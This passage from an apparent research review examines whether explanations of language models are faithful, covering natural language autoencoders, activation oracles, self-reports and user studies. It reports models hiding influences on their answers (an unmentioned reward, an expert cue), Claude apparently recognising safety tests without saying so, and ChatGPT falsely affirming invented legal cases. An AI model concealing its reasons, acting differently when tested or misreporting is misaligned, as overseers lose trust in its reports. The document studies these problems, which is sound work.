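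The finished versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE does not measure the share of statements that are true. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three, but its explanations did best on four of five tests that checked for information known to be in the activation.

### Evidence that the text reflects the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the activation at the line break. The explanation mentioned rabbits repeatedly, before Opus had written a second line that ended in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, *Δ*. Then they added it to Opus's own activation:

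*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ *Δ* / ‖*Δ*‖

When *α*, the strength of the change, was high enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more in another layer or be spread over several tokens.

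In a second experiment, the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference to the activation produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. This edit did not simply insert the desired answer, as "mouse" may have done in the couplet. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment seemed impossible to repeat through Anthropic's public interface.

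The most persuasive case, which involves no editing, is an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, even at tokens before the prompt mentioned vodka, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations named the right language well before the reply began and rarely named another foreign language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

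Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations with sparse-autoencoder features and generally found strong agreement. This is reassuring because the features come from a different method, but agreement is hard to measure. The explanations tend to make specific claims while features usually represent broad concepts, so a feature for Korean history would support an explanation that names the wrong Korean king.

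### Invented details

The explanations contain many details that aren't in the original text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Anthropic gives another example, in which an explanation attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them.

Explanations are more reliable about broad themes than about specifics. In figures for Opus 4.6 quoted in the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 per cent for named people and things and 24 per cent for details. False claims were usually still related to the text's subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. Such repetition is only modest evidence, though, because neighbouring activations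 come from nearly the same text and the verbaliser can make the same mistake about each.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor can catch false claims, which shouldn't help it recover the activation. They deleted one claim at a time and found that deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more on average than deleting a false one. But the results for single claims were so noisy that they consider the reconstructor only a weak check.

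Two later tests of a released version for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were less encouraging. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims to false ones and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of the claims. That is a lower bound, because the test often misses information known to be in the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to choose between explanations, and it selected the right explanation over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it selected the original over a copy with one claim falsified only 60.2 per cent of the time, which, with a sample of 35, is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Denamganaï had to assume that the original claims were true. Many such claims are false, so the test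 may understate the reconstructor's accuracy.

The Alignment Forum experiment shows that the score depends little on truth. Researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one from ordinary summaries and one from summaries that Claude was told to make false.

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after the warm start | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
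| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70, although one made true claims about ten times as often. A user who saw only those scores could not have told which one's explanations were more accurate. After the warm start, 21 per cent of the ordinary version's claims were true, and further training lowered that share. Its false summaries probably scored well partly because they still quoted the last word of each passage correctly. A version trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and Opus 4.6's explanations are far more accurate.

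Rewarding true claims directly seems to make explanations more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added such a reward for the last 50 training steps, with a language model as the judge, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge can only check claims against the passage, so the method does not directly verify claims about the model's reasoning.

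### Can a text identify an activation without describing it?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. In their example, one part of an explanation lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other describes the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. In that case, the score would stay the same if the second part were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did that night may still describe the suspect well enough for the police to pick them out.

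The experiment with false summaries confirms that Šekrst and Geld are right about the score. The editing experiments are a more serious challenge, because changing a description changed what Opus did. Šekrst and Geld reply that "mouse" simply directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The evidence about what the state does comes from adding the difference to Opus and observing the output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description that led to the same region.

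This reply seems correct, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal. An explanation that has passed an editing test has support that the score alone could not give it. The autoencoder makes such tests fairly easy, because someone can edit a sentence instead of designing a matching pair of prompts.

The edits also test the reconstructor more than the verbaliser. Adding a "mouse" direction might make Opus write about mice whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". A direction that means "even numbers are penalised" could produce odd numbers whatever Opus had represented before. A more direct test of the original explanation would delete the claims about rabbits without adding anything, and check whether "rabbit" became less likely. Deleting an unrelated claim of the same length should have little effect.

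The Russian case is better evidence for the verbaliser because the generated text led researchers to a fault they could confirm without it. But a few successful cases don't show how often such leads fail.

The objection is strongest when nobody can look up the answer. In one safety test, Opus had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an explanation generated from its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such explanations were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and tended to become rarer when they made the test prompts more realistic. They also pushed the activations towards or away from a state associated with being tested, and the explanations changed accordingly.

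Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only indicated that the prompt looked artificial would change in the same ways. The results are good evidence that something in Opus distinguishes tests from real conversations, but weaker evidence that Opus believes it is being tested, which is how most people would read the sentence.

Šekrst and Geld suggest showing the two kinds of claim in separate fields and marking any claim about what a state does as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. Tools for end users could adopt this quite easily. Software could also edit each claim and mark it as unverified if the edit doesn't change the reconstruction.

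### Does the text reveal more than the input?

An accurate explanation is of little use if it only repeats what the user typed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem by comparing answers from methods that read activations with answers from a model given only the original text and the question. The questions cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

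| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| All activations, after LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |

Reading activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as LatentQA on most tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in evaluating oracles, which can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Activations may still contain information beyond the text, but questions that can be answered from the text can't show whether a method finds it.

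Li and colleagues therefore taught a subject model facts about invented people with invented countries and foods. Neither method recovered any of the facts. In the reverse experiment, the reading model had been taught the facts and the subject model had not. The LatentQA reader still gave the correct answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. A user would have had no way to tell that these answers came from the reading model instead of the subject model.

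More recent methods do better. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles could recover biographical facts that a subject model had learned in extra training and that were not in the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an ordinary model's activations from those of a model playing Taboo. The text generated from the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. If both models read the same prompt, most of the prompt's content should cancel out, so this is decent evidence that the text reflects information inside the model.

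In a test closer to everyday reading, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of four to eight of its activations than when it read the document. The explanations contained information that Qwen could not report when asked. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so a user with access to a better model might learn more by showing it the text.

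For users who want to know why a model behaved as it did, the most relevant test is in Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and measured how editing the prompt affected it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

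Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with a natural language autoencoder than with the conversation alone, and neither activation oracles nor sparse autoencoders helped. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the cause was explicitly stated in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A user might infer the connection without noticing that it is missing from the text.

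### The public demo and its publicity

Anyone can try the method on Neuronpedia, which offers autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, each for a single layer. The user chats with the model, clicks a token and reads the text generated from the activation there. The user can also edit either side of the conversation. In Neuronpedia's example, the user changes "cat" to "dog" in the model's reply and asks for an explanation of the new word.

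Visitors can use these controls to check an explanation. They can compare it with the conversation, click neighbouring tokens to see which themes recur, and change a word to see whether the explanation changes too. These checks catch invented quotations and names, but they don't show whether the model used what the explanation describes. Even an explanation that changes with every edit may reflect only the conversation. Neuronpedia warns visitors that the explanations can be wrong.

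The same blog post introduces the method as a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English". Anthropic's announcement is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and says that, unlike earlier tools, the method "does speak for itself—literally". Further down, Anthropic warns that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the conversation, and says its researchers read for themes and look for other evidence before they fully trust a finding.

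The technical paper is more careful than the announcement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that training doesn't explicitly encourage faithful explanations, and that the verbaliser could infer things the activation doesn't contain. The difference is clearest in the figures for test awareness. The announcement reports signs of awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from one coding test and 26 per cent of problems from another, and concludes that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than it says. The paper counts a transcript as aware if the explanation for any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentions a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare situations.

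The press went further. Šekrst and Geld cite GIGAZINE, which described the method as converting AI models' thoughts into language, and 36Kr, which announced in a headline that an AI's inner monologue had been exposed. They worry that a regulator who reads such reports will treat an explanation as testimony, or treat the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. The second mistake would be serious because explanations can omit what appears in the model's written reasoning. In the blackmail test, Opus's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the explanations did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens covered so little of each reply. Even explanations of tokens right beside those remarks did not mention a test.

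## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Some scores published with explanations can't show that an explanation is false. An autoencoder trained on deliberately false summaries got almost the same reconstruction score as one trained on ordinary summaries, and ELIA's claim checker approved statements about OLMo that its data could not test. A useful test needs an explanation that implies something specific about the subject model's behaviour, so that the behaviour can prove it wrong. The outcome must also not depend on the explainer. For this reason, Šekrst and Geld consider the Dallas experiment the best available standard. In that experiment, swapping Texas features for California ones made Claude answer "Sacramento".

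Researchers have three main ways to meet these conditions. In a *prediction test*, an observer sees one of the subject model's answers and forecasts its answers to changed inputs, with and without the explanation:

prediction gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = prediction gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

The normalised gain is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. It is negative if the explanation makes the forecasts worse.

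An *intervention test* changes the cause that the explanation names, or supplies that cause alone. The change can be to the input or, as in activation patching, to an internal state. For a factor *f*:

necessity(*f*) = share of runs in which changing only *f* changes the answer

sufficiency(*f*) = share of runs in which keeping *f* and removing the other factors preserves the answer

A factor can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. In the earlier review "not bad at all", the word "not" is necessary for the positive rating but not sufficient, since "not at all" gets a negative one. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", each word may be sufficient for a negative rating without being necessary.

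In a *planted-answer test*, researchers train a model so that they know what decides its answers, then see whether the explainer finds it.

### One explanation, three tests

Suppose a housing association uses a model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. The model marks "Water is leaking through the kitchen ceiling!" as urgent, and the explanation reads "Urgent because the tenant reports a leak." The model is actually responding only to the exclamation mark, but nobody knows that yet.

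Without the explanation, an observer correctly predicts the model's answers to 60 of 100 other requests. With it, the observer predicts "urgent" for every leak and "routine" for everything else, and gets 80 right, because tenants who report leaks tend to use exclamation marks. The gain is 0.20 and the normalised gain is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so the explanation passes.

This result supports using the explanation to predict answers to similar requests, but it doesn't show that leaks cause the answers. The observer erred on exactly the 20 requests that had either a leak or an exclamation mark, but not both. On a test of only such requests, the observer would have got every one wrong.

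The developers then edit the original request:

| Request | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water is leaking through the kitchen ceiling! | Urgent | |
| Paint is peeling from the kitchen ceiling! | Urgent | The leak is not necessary |
| Water is leaking through the kitchen ceiling. | Routine | The leak is not sufficient |

The explanation fails both parts of the intervention test, so the leak did not decide this answer. Two edits don't prove that leaks never matter or that the exclamation mark decides every request.

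Finally, the developers train a copy of the model on requests they have relabelled so that any request mentioning a balcony is marked urgent. They confirm that the copy follows this rule, then run the same explainer on it. The explainer mentions the balcony in 95 of 100 explanations, good evidence that it can find a single decisive word. But it may be much worse at detecting punctuation, and the result doesn't apply directly to the original model. If the developers had skipped the intervention test, they would have had two good scores for a false explanation.

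### What removal tests can get wrong

For highlighted words, researchers often measure the change in the model's probability, *p*, instead of counting changed answers. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for comparing explanations, introduced the usual pair of measures:

sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(highlighted words only)

comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

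Here a low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlighted words alone support the answer almost as well as the whole text does. Comprehensiveness should be high, meaning the answer loses support when those words are removed.

The two measures can rank explanations differently. The table uses the invented probabilities from the earlier film review (0.90 for the whole text) and an assumed 0.35 for "not" on its own.

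| Highlighted | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.94 | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| "not" | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Highlighting both words does better on sufficiency, while highlighting "not" alone does better on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that neither measure is simply mistaken, because each tests a different claim. Developers have to decide what their explanation is supposed to mean before they choose a test. For example, US law requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who wants to know what to change probably cares more about necessity, since a reason can be sufficient for a refusal even if fixing it would not help.

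In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the reasons language models gave for their own decisions. They ran Claude, GPT and Gemini models in eight configurations. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers and named the three of 18 client details that had most influenced the choice. To measure necessity, the researchers replaced a detail with the most different valid value. To measure sufficiency, they kept the original detail and masked the other 17.

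The models' rankings of their three reasons agreed only weakly with either measure, with average correlations of about 0.35. In 58 per cent of responses, at least one detail the model had not named scored higher than one it had named. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because with 15 unnamed details and only three runs for each, the highest unnamed score can exceed the lowest named score by chance. The models did better at naming what made a prompt risky. But counting the reasons they cited would have misled a reviewer about what most affected their risk scores, because they cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, while harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger effects.

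Removing parts of an input can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that deleting a comma may be enough to change its answer. The model may also keep predicting a sentiment after testers have removed every word that expresses it. Testers can see how much the answers vary anyway by repeating the unedited input and making a few harmless edits.

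Image tests also need a control for the effect of editing itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from each photograph. It also ran photographs through the editor without removing anything, which changed the models' answers less than removing an object did. The models' written reasoning sometimes omitted an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little effect.

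### Checking that the plant took hold

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to test heatmap methods on text classifiers that have learned to rely on particular planted words, so the correct explanation is known in advance. Some versions of these methods that earlier work had dismissed revealed the shortcuts better than versions it had recommended. Performance on this kind of test is a stronger reason to choose a method than a heatmap that looks sensible.

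The test works only if the model has learned the planted rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes what determines the labels from what influences the model's predictions. If a model trained on the relabelled repair requests had learned to use "terrace" as well as "balcony", an explainer that named "terrace" would describe the model correctly, even though "terrace" is not part of the planted rule.

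In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), researchers gave five models hidden rules that should override their usual answers. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed the rules 33.7 per cent of the time, while the others did so 88 to 97 per cent of the time. An explanation that left out the rule would often have been correct for the smallest model, but a test that assumed the model had followed the rule would have marked it wrong.

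### A chatbot's account of its own answer

People most often encounter explanations when they ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The subject model is then also the explainer, so an outside check is especially important. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the prediction test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave soon, and explained its answers.

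Five language models acted as observers. Each received a question and the subject model's answer, then predicted the subject model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. In six of the seven datasets, the similar question came from another real record that differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas, for which the researchers generated the pairs. The seven datasets contained 7,000 pairs in total.

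GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. This gain of 9.55 points is 34.7 per cent of the 27.5 points available, a proportion called the normalised gain. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so even with the best explanations, observers made almost two thirds as many errors as they did without them. No explanation could have removed every error, because the models' answers vary between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible normalised gain was about 78 per cent, and its explanations achieved 36 per cent.

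The average gain was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than make it swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also let the car continue when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it made the car swerve.

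Depending on the model, all five observers were wrong on 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. They count an explanation even if the observers were also wrong without it, so the total probably includes some questions where the answer was hard to predict.

A sensible explanation might help an observer even if it doesn't reflect the subject model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced some explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer.

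| Model family | Normalised gain from the models' own explanations | Normalised gain from other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations helped observers more than another model's explanations of the same answers. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the same gain, so observers could have learned most of the same things from them.

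Even the small remaining advantage may not come from introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an earlier study of judgements about language, in which models' apparent advantage at reporting on themselves came largely from similarity between models. The swap used only models from other families, so a closely related model might have explained the subject model's answers just as well.

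The test is also a limited guide for users. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12. The results don't show how much people would gain, or whether the explanations would help predict longer answers.

### Can a model report how it reached an answer?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a chatbot's account of its own answer isn't really an explanation. When a user asks why, the model runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar argues that this text cannot reflect the activations, weights or training data that produced the answer, because the model has no access to them. Sarkar calls such accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. They can do harm. The New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented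 had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had said they were.

Sarkar is right that a fluent account is no evidence of access, but "cannot" seems too strong. When a transformer explains an answer in the same conversation, attention can draw on the states at the positions where the model read the question and wrote the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses those states to explain itself. Mayne and colleagues' results don't settle this, because an account can help with forecasts even if the model wrote it without access to those states.

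The best evidence that models can report something accurate about themselves comes from a test in which researchers planted the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing between flats. The researchers gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices, without including the weights in the training data. The models' new choices closely followed the weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, which indicates that the models had learned them.

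In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common-sense guessing as the main reason for the higher correlations. Further training in reporting weights for other characters raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

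These reports describe how the models had learned to choose, rather than what happened during one particular choice. Planting a cue in a question tests whether a model can report what influenced that particular answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying an expert had concluded that a certain wrong option was correct. This raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent.

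A model may have access to a cause while writing an explanation that omits it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for signs of the cue inside the models. In one of them, changing the activations along a direction that represented the cue had a clear effect on the explanation. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the cue had named. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access to the cue is "not established", since the models might use it in some way that the experiments missed.

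Other researchers change a model's activations directly and ask whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes detected a concept inserted into their activations, and occasionally named it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that Llama-3.1-70B could do something similar. But when they used an ordinary prompt to make it fixate on a topic, it often reported an inserted thought as well, and it performed near chance when it had to tell the two situations apart. The model may have detected something unusual without recognizing that the change was internal.

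In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters and found that none could tell altered runs from unaltered ones better than chance. A simple classifier that read the activations of two of the models was right 75 per cent of the time for one and 96 per cent for the other, so their activations did contain the information. A model trained specifically to report such changes was almost perfect, so the test could have detected the ability.

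*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. These studies differ in their models and questions, and noticing an artificial disturbance is a different skill from knowing the reason for an answer. So far, it seems reasonable to treat a chatbot's account as a rough guide to how it tends to decide, but not as a record of how it reached a particular answer. Sarkar proposes a chatbot warning that includes the words "incapable of explaining my own behaviour". A warning that the account may leave out the real reason would fit the newer results better.

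### Three inexpensive controls

Designers can find out where a prediction gain comes from by giving the observer different texts. The table continues the invented repair example.

| What the observer reads besides the model's answer | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| An explanation of a different urgent request | 66 |
| An explanation from a model that saw only the request and the answer | 79 |
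| The tool's explanation, reworded | 80 |
| The tool's explanation | 80 |

Swapping explanations between inputs shows how much an explanation helps even when it was written for a different input. Here, that effect accounts for 6 of the 20 points. The swapped explanation should come from an input that received the same answer, or the observer may notice that it doesn't fit. Designers should also record confidence, because in the electricity forecasts described earlier, explanations of the wrong week raised it nearly as much as explanations of the right one.

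Rewording an explanation changes its style but keeps every claim. If the score falls, the observer may have been relying on the wording, such as a hesitant tone that gave away a borderline decision. Designers can also change one claim and keep the style. If the explanation then cites a broken window instead of a leak and the forecasts are just as good, the observer wasn't using the stated reason. In a related check, Mayne and colleagues reworded the request for an explanation, and Qwen3-32B's normalised gain stayed between 26 and 30 per cent.

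The comparison with an outside explainer is the most informative in this example. A model that saw only the request and the answer would also guess that the leak made the request urgent, and its explanation does almost as well as the tool's. Access to the subject model's internals has added at most one point, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. Li and colleagues used the same kind of control to test methods that read activations.

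These controls need little more than extra calls to a language model, although small differences take many examples to measure. In Mayne and colleagues' swap, the models' own explanations had an advantage of about one percentage point of accuracy, which the team could detect only because they had thousands of pairs. A designer who can run only one control should probably choose the outside explainer, because a tool that can't beat it gives users no more help with forecasts than a good guess would.

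## How people judge explanations, and what helps them catch wrong ones

Developers can use language models as observers in a prediction test and run as many controls as they like, but a bank customer or a patient has to decide whether to believe a single explanation after reading it. Researchers have run many experiments on such decisions, but none of those described here showed people a model's activations. Participants saw scores for words, image regions or table entries, or read text written by a model. The results probably carry over to displays of activations, which are less familiar and harder to check, but that is an inference.

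### Four things a study can measure

Some studies measure whether people like an explanation or trust the system more after reading it. Others measure whether people feel they understand the model. It takes more work to test whether people can predict the model's next answer, or whether they reject a false explanation.

A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 finding by Hase and colleagues that people's preferences among explanations did not match how well they could predict the model. Similarly, PatchLens users tended to rate their understanding above their test scores, and people found the first trait sunburst helpful although it did not change how they revised their chatbots.

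Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

High approval can hide users' failure to catch wrong explanations. In an invented example, a tool gives its users 200 explanations, and the researchers know that half are true of the model and half are false. The users accept 80 per cent of the true ones and 70 per cent of the false ones.

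| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true explanations | 80 | 20 |
| 100 false explanations | 70 | 30 |

The users approve 150 of the 200 explanations, or 75 per cent, which would look good in a satisfaction survey. But 70 of those 150 are false. The users judge 110 explanations correctly, or 55 per cent, and tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. A simple measure of how well they tell the two kinds apart is:

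discrimination = share of true explanations accepted − share of false explanations accepted

The difference here is 80 − 70 = 10 points, on a scale where 0 means people can't tell them apart and 100 means they can do so perfectly.

Suppose the designers add a warning, and acceptance falls to 60 per cent for true explanations and 50 per cent for false ones. Users accept fewer false explanations but also reject 20 more true ones, and discrimination is still 10 points. Overall accuracy can mislead too. If only 20 of the 200 explanations were false, the original users would judge 75 per cent correctly, while someone who believed every explanation would be right about 90 per cent of them.

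Most of the experiments below measure whether people reject a wrong answer, which differs from rejecting a false explanation. A faithful explanation should sometimes make people reject the answer, as when a heatmap shows that an image classifier recognised a horse by a copyright tag. A false explanation can also accompany a correct answer, and a person who accepts both has still learned something untrue about the model.

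### Text, heatmaps and chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays. An AI system suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

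Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was about the patient, from 1 to 7, but not how faithful it was to the classifier. An explanation could correctly describe a shadow on the left lung that the classifier never used. The study therefore shows how explanations affect people's ability to catch a mistaken AI system, but it can't show whether clinicians notice an unfaithful explanation.

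| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |

The clinicians liked text best and heatmaps least. They also thought the system with heatmaps was on average 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

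Across all the X-rays, no type of explanation made a significant difference to the clinicians' accuracy. When the AI was wrong, though, their accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. The most harmful texts were relatively correct but came with a wrong suggestion, such as bleeding in the lungs. Clinicians who read these were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than clinicians who had no explanation.

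The way the software wrote the explanations probably contributed. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, and it explained whatever finding the classifier had already chosen, so even wrong findings came with reasons in the language clinicians are used to hearing from colleagues.

Text and a heatmap together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, so that right suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor ones. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone, perhaps because the clinicians used the heatmap to check the text. But clinicians can't know beforehand whether quality and advice match, and when they did not, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The combination seemed to lower it by 3.9 points, a difference just short of statistical significance.

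### Misreading a shaded word

Heatmaps of text have a different problem, because people judge a word's importance by more than its shading. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, each with some words shaded red. The workers rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so a word's length and meaning had no connection with its colour, and any effect they had on the ratings came from the reader.

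Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the heatmaps as intended. But several irrelevant things also mattered:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they cover a larger coloured area.
- Words in long sentences seemed less important than equally dark words in short ones.
- Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.
- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, presumably because readers would have relied on them themselves.

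One worker saw a full stop shaded red and rated it only 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important. Judging this way could easily lead people to dismiss a faithful result, such as the high-scoring full stop in ELIA's example.

The effects of word length and sentence length, and the upward drift, recurred when 25 German speakers read heatmaps for a fact-checking task. In a third study, which used real integrated-gradients scores instead of random ones, word length still distorted the ratings, but the effect of strong sentiment did not reappear. Only one experiment therefore supports the sentiment effect, though workers' comments also suggest that they mixed their own opinions with the model's output.

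Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the shading of nearby words also changes how important a word seems, and that the effect differs between words on the left and on the right. In "not bad at all", a reader's impression of "bad" may therefore depend partly on how dark "not" is. They question whether tools should keep scoring text word by word.

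Bar charts are an easy improvement. When Schuff and colleagues drew the scores as bars instead of shading, word length no longer affected the ratings. Adjusting the colours to compensate for people's predicted errors reduced the drift over time. Both changes help people read the scores correctly but don't help them notice when the scores are wrong.

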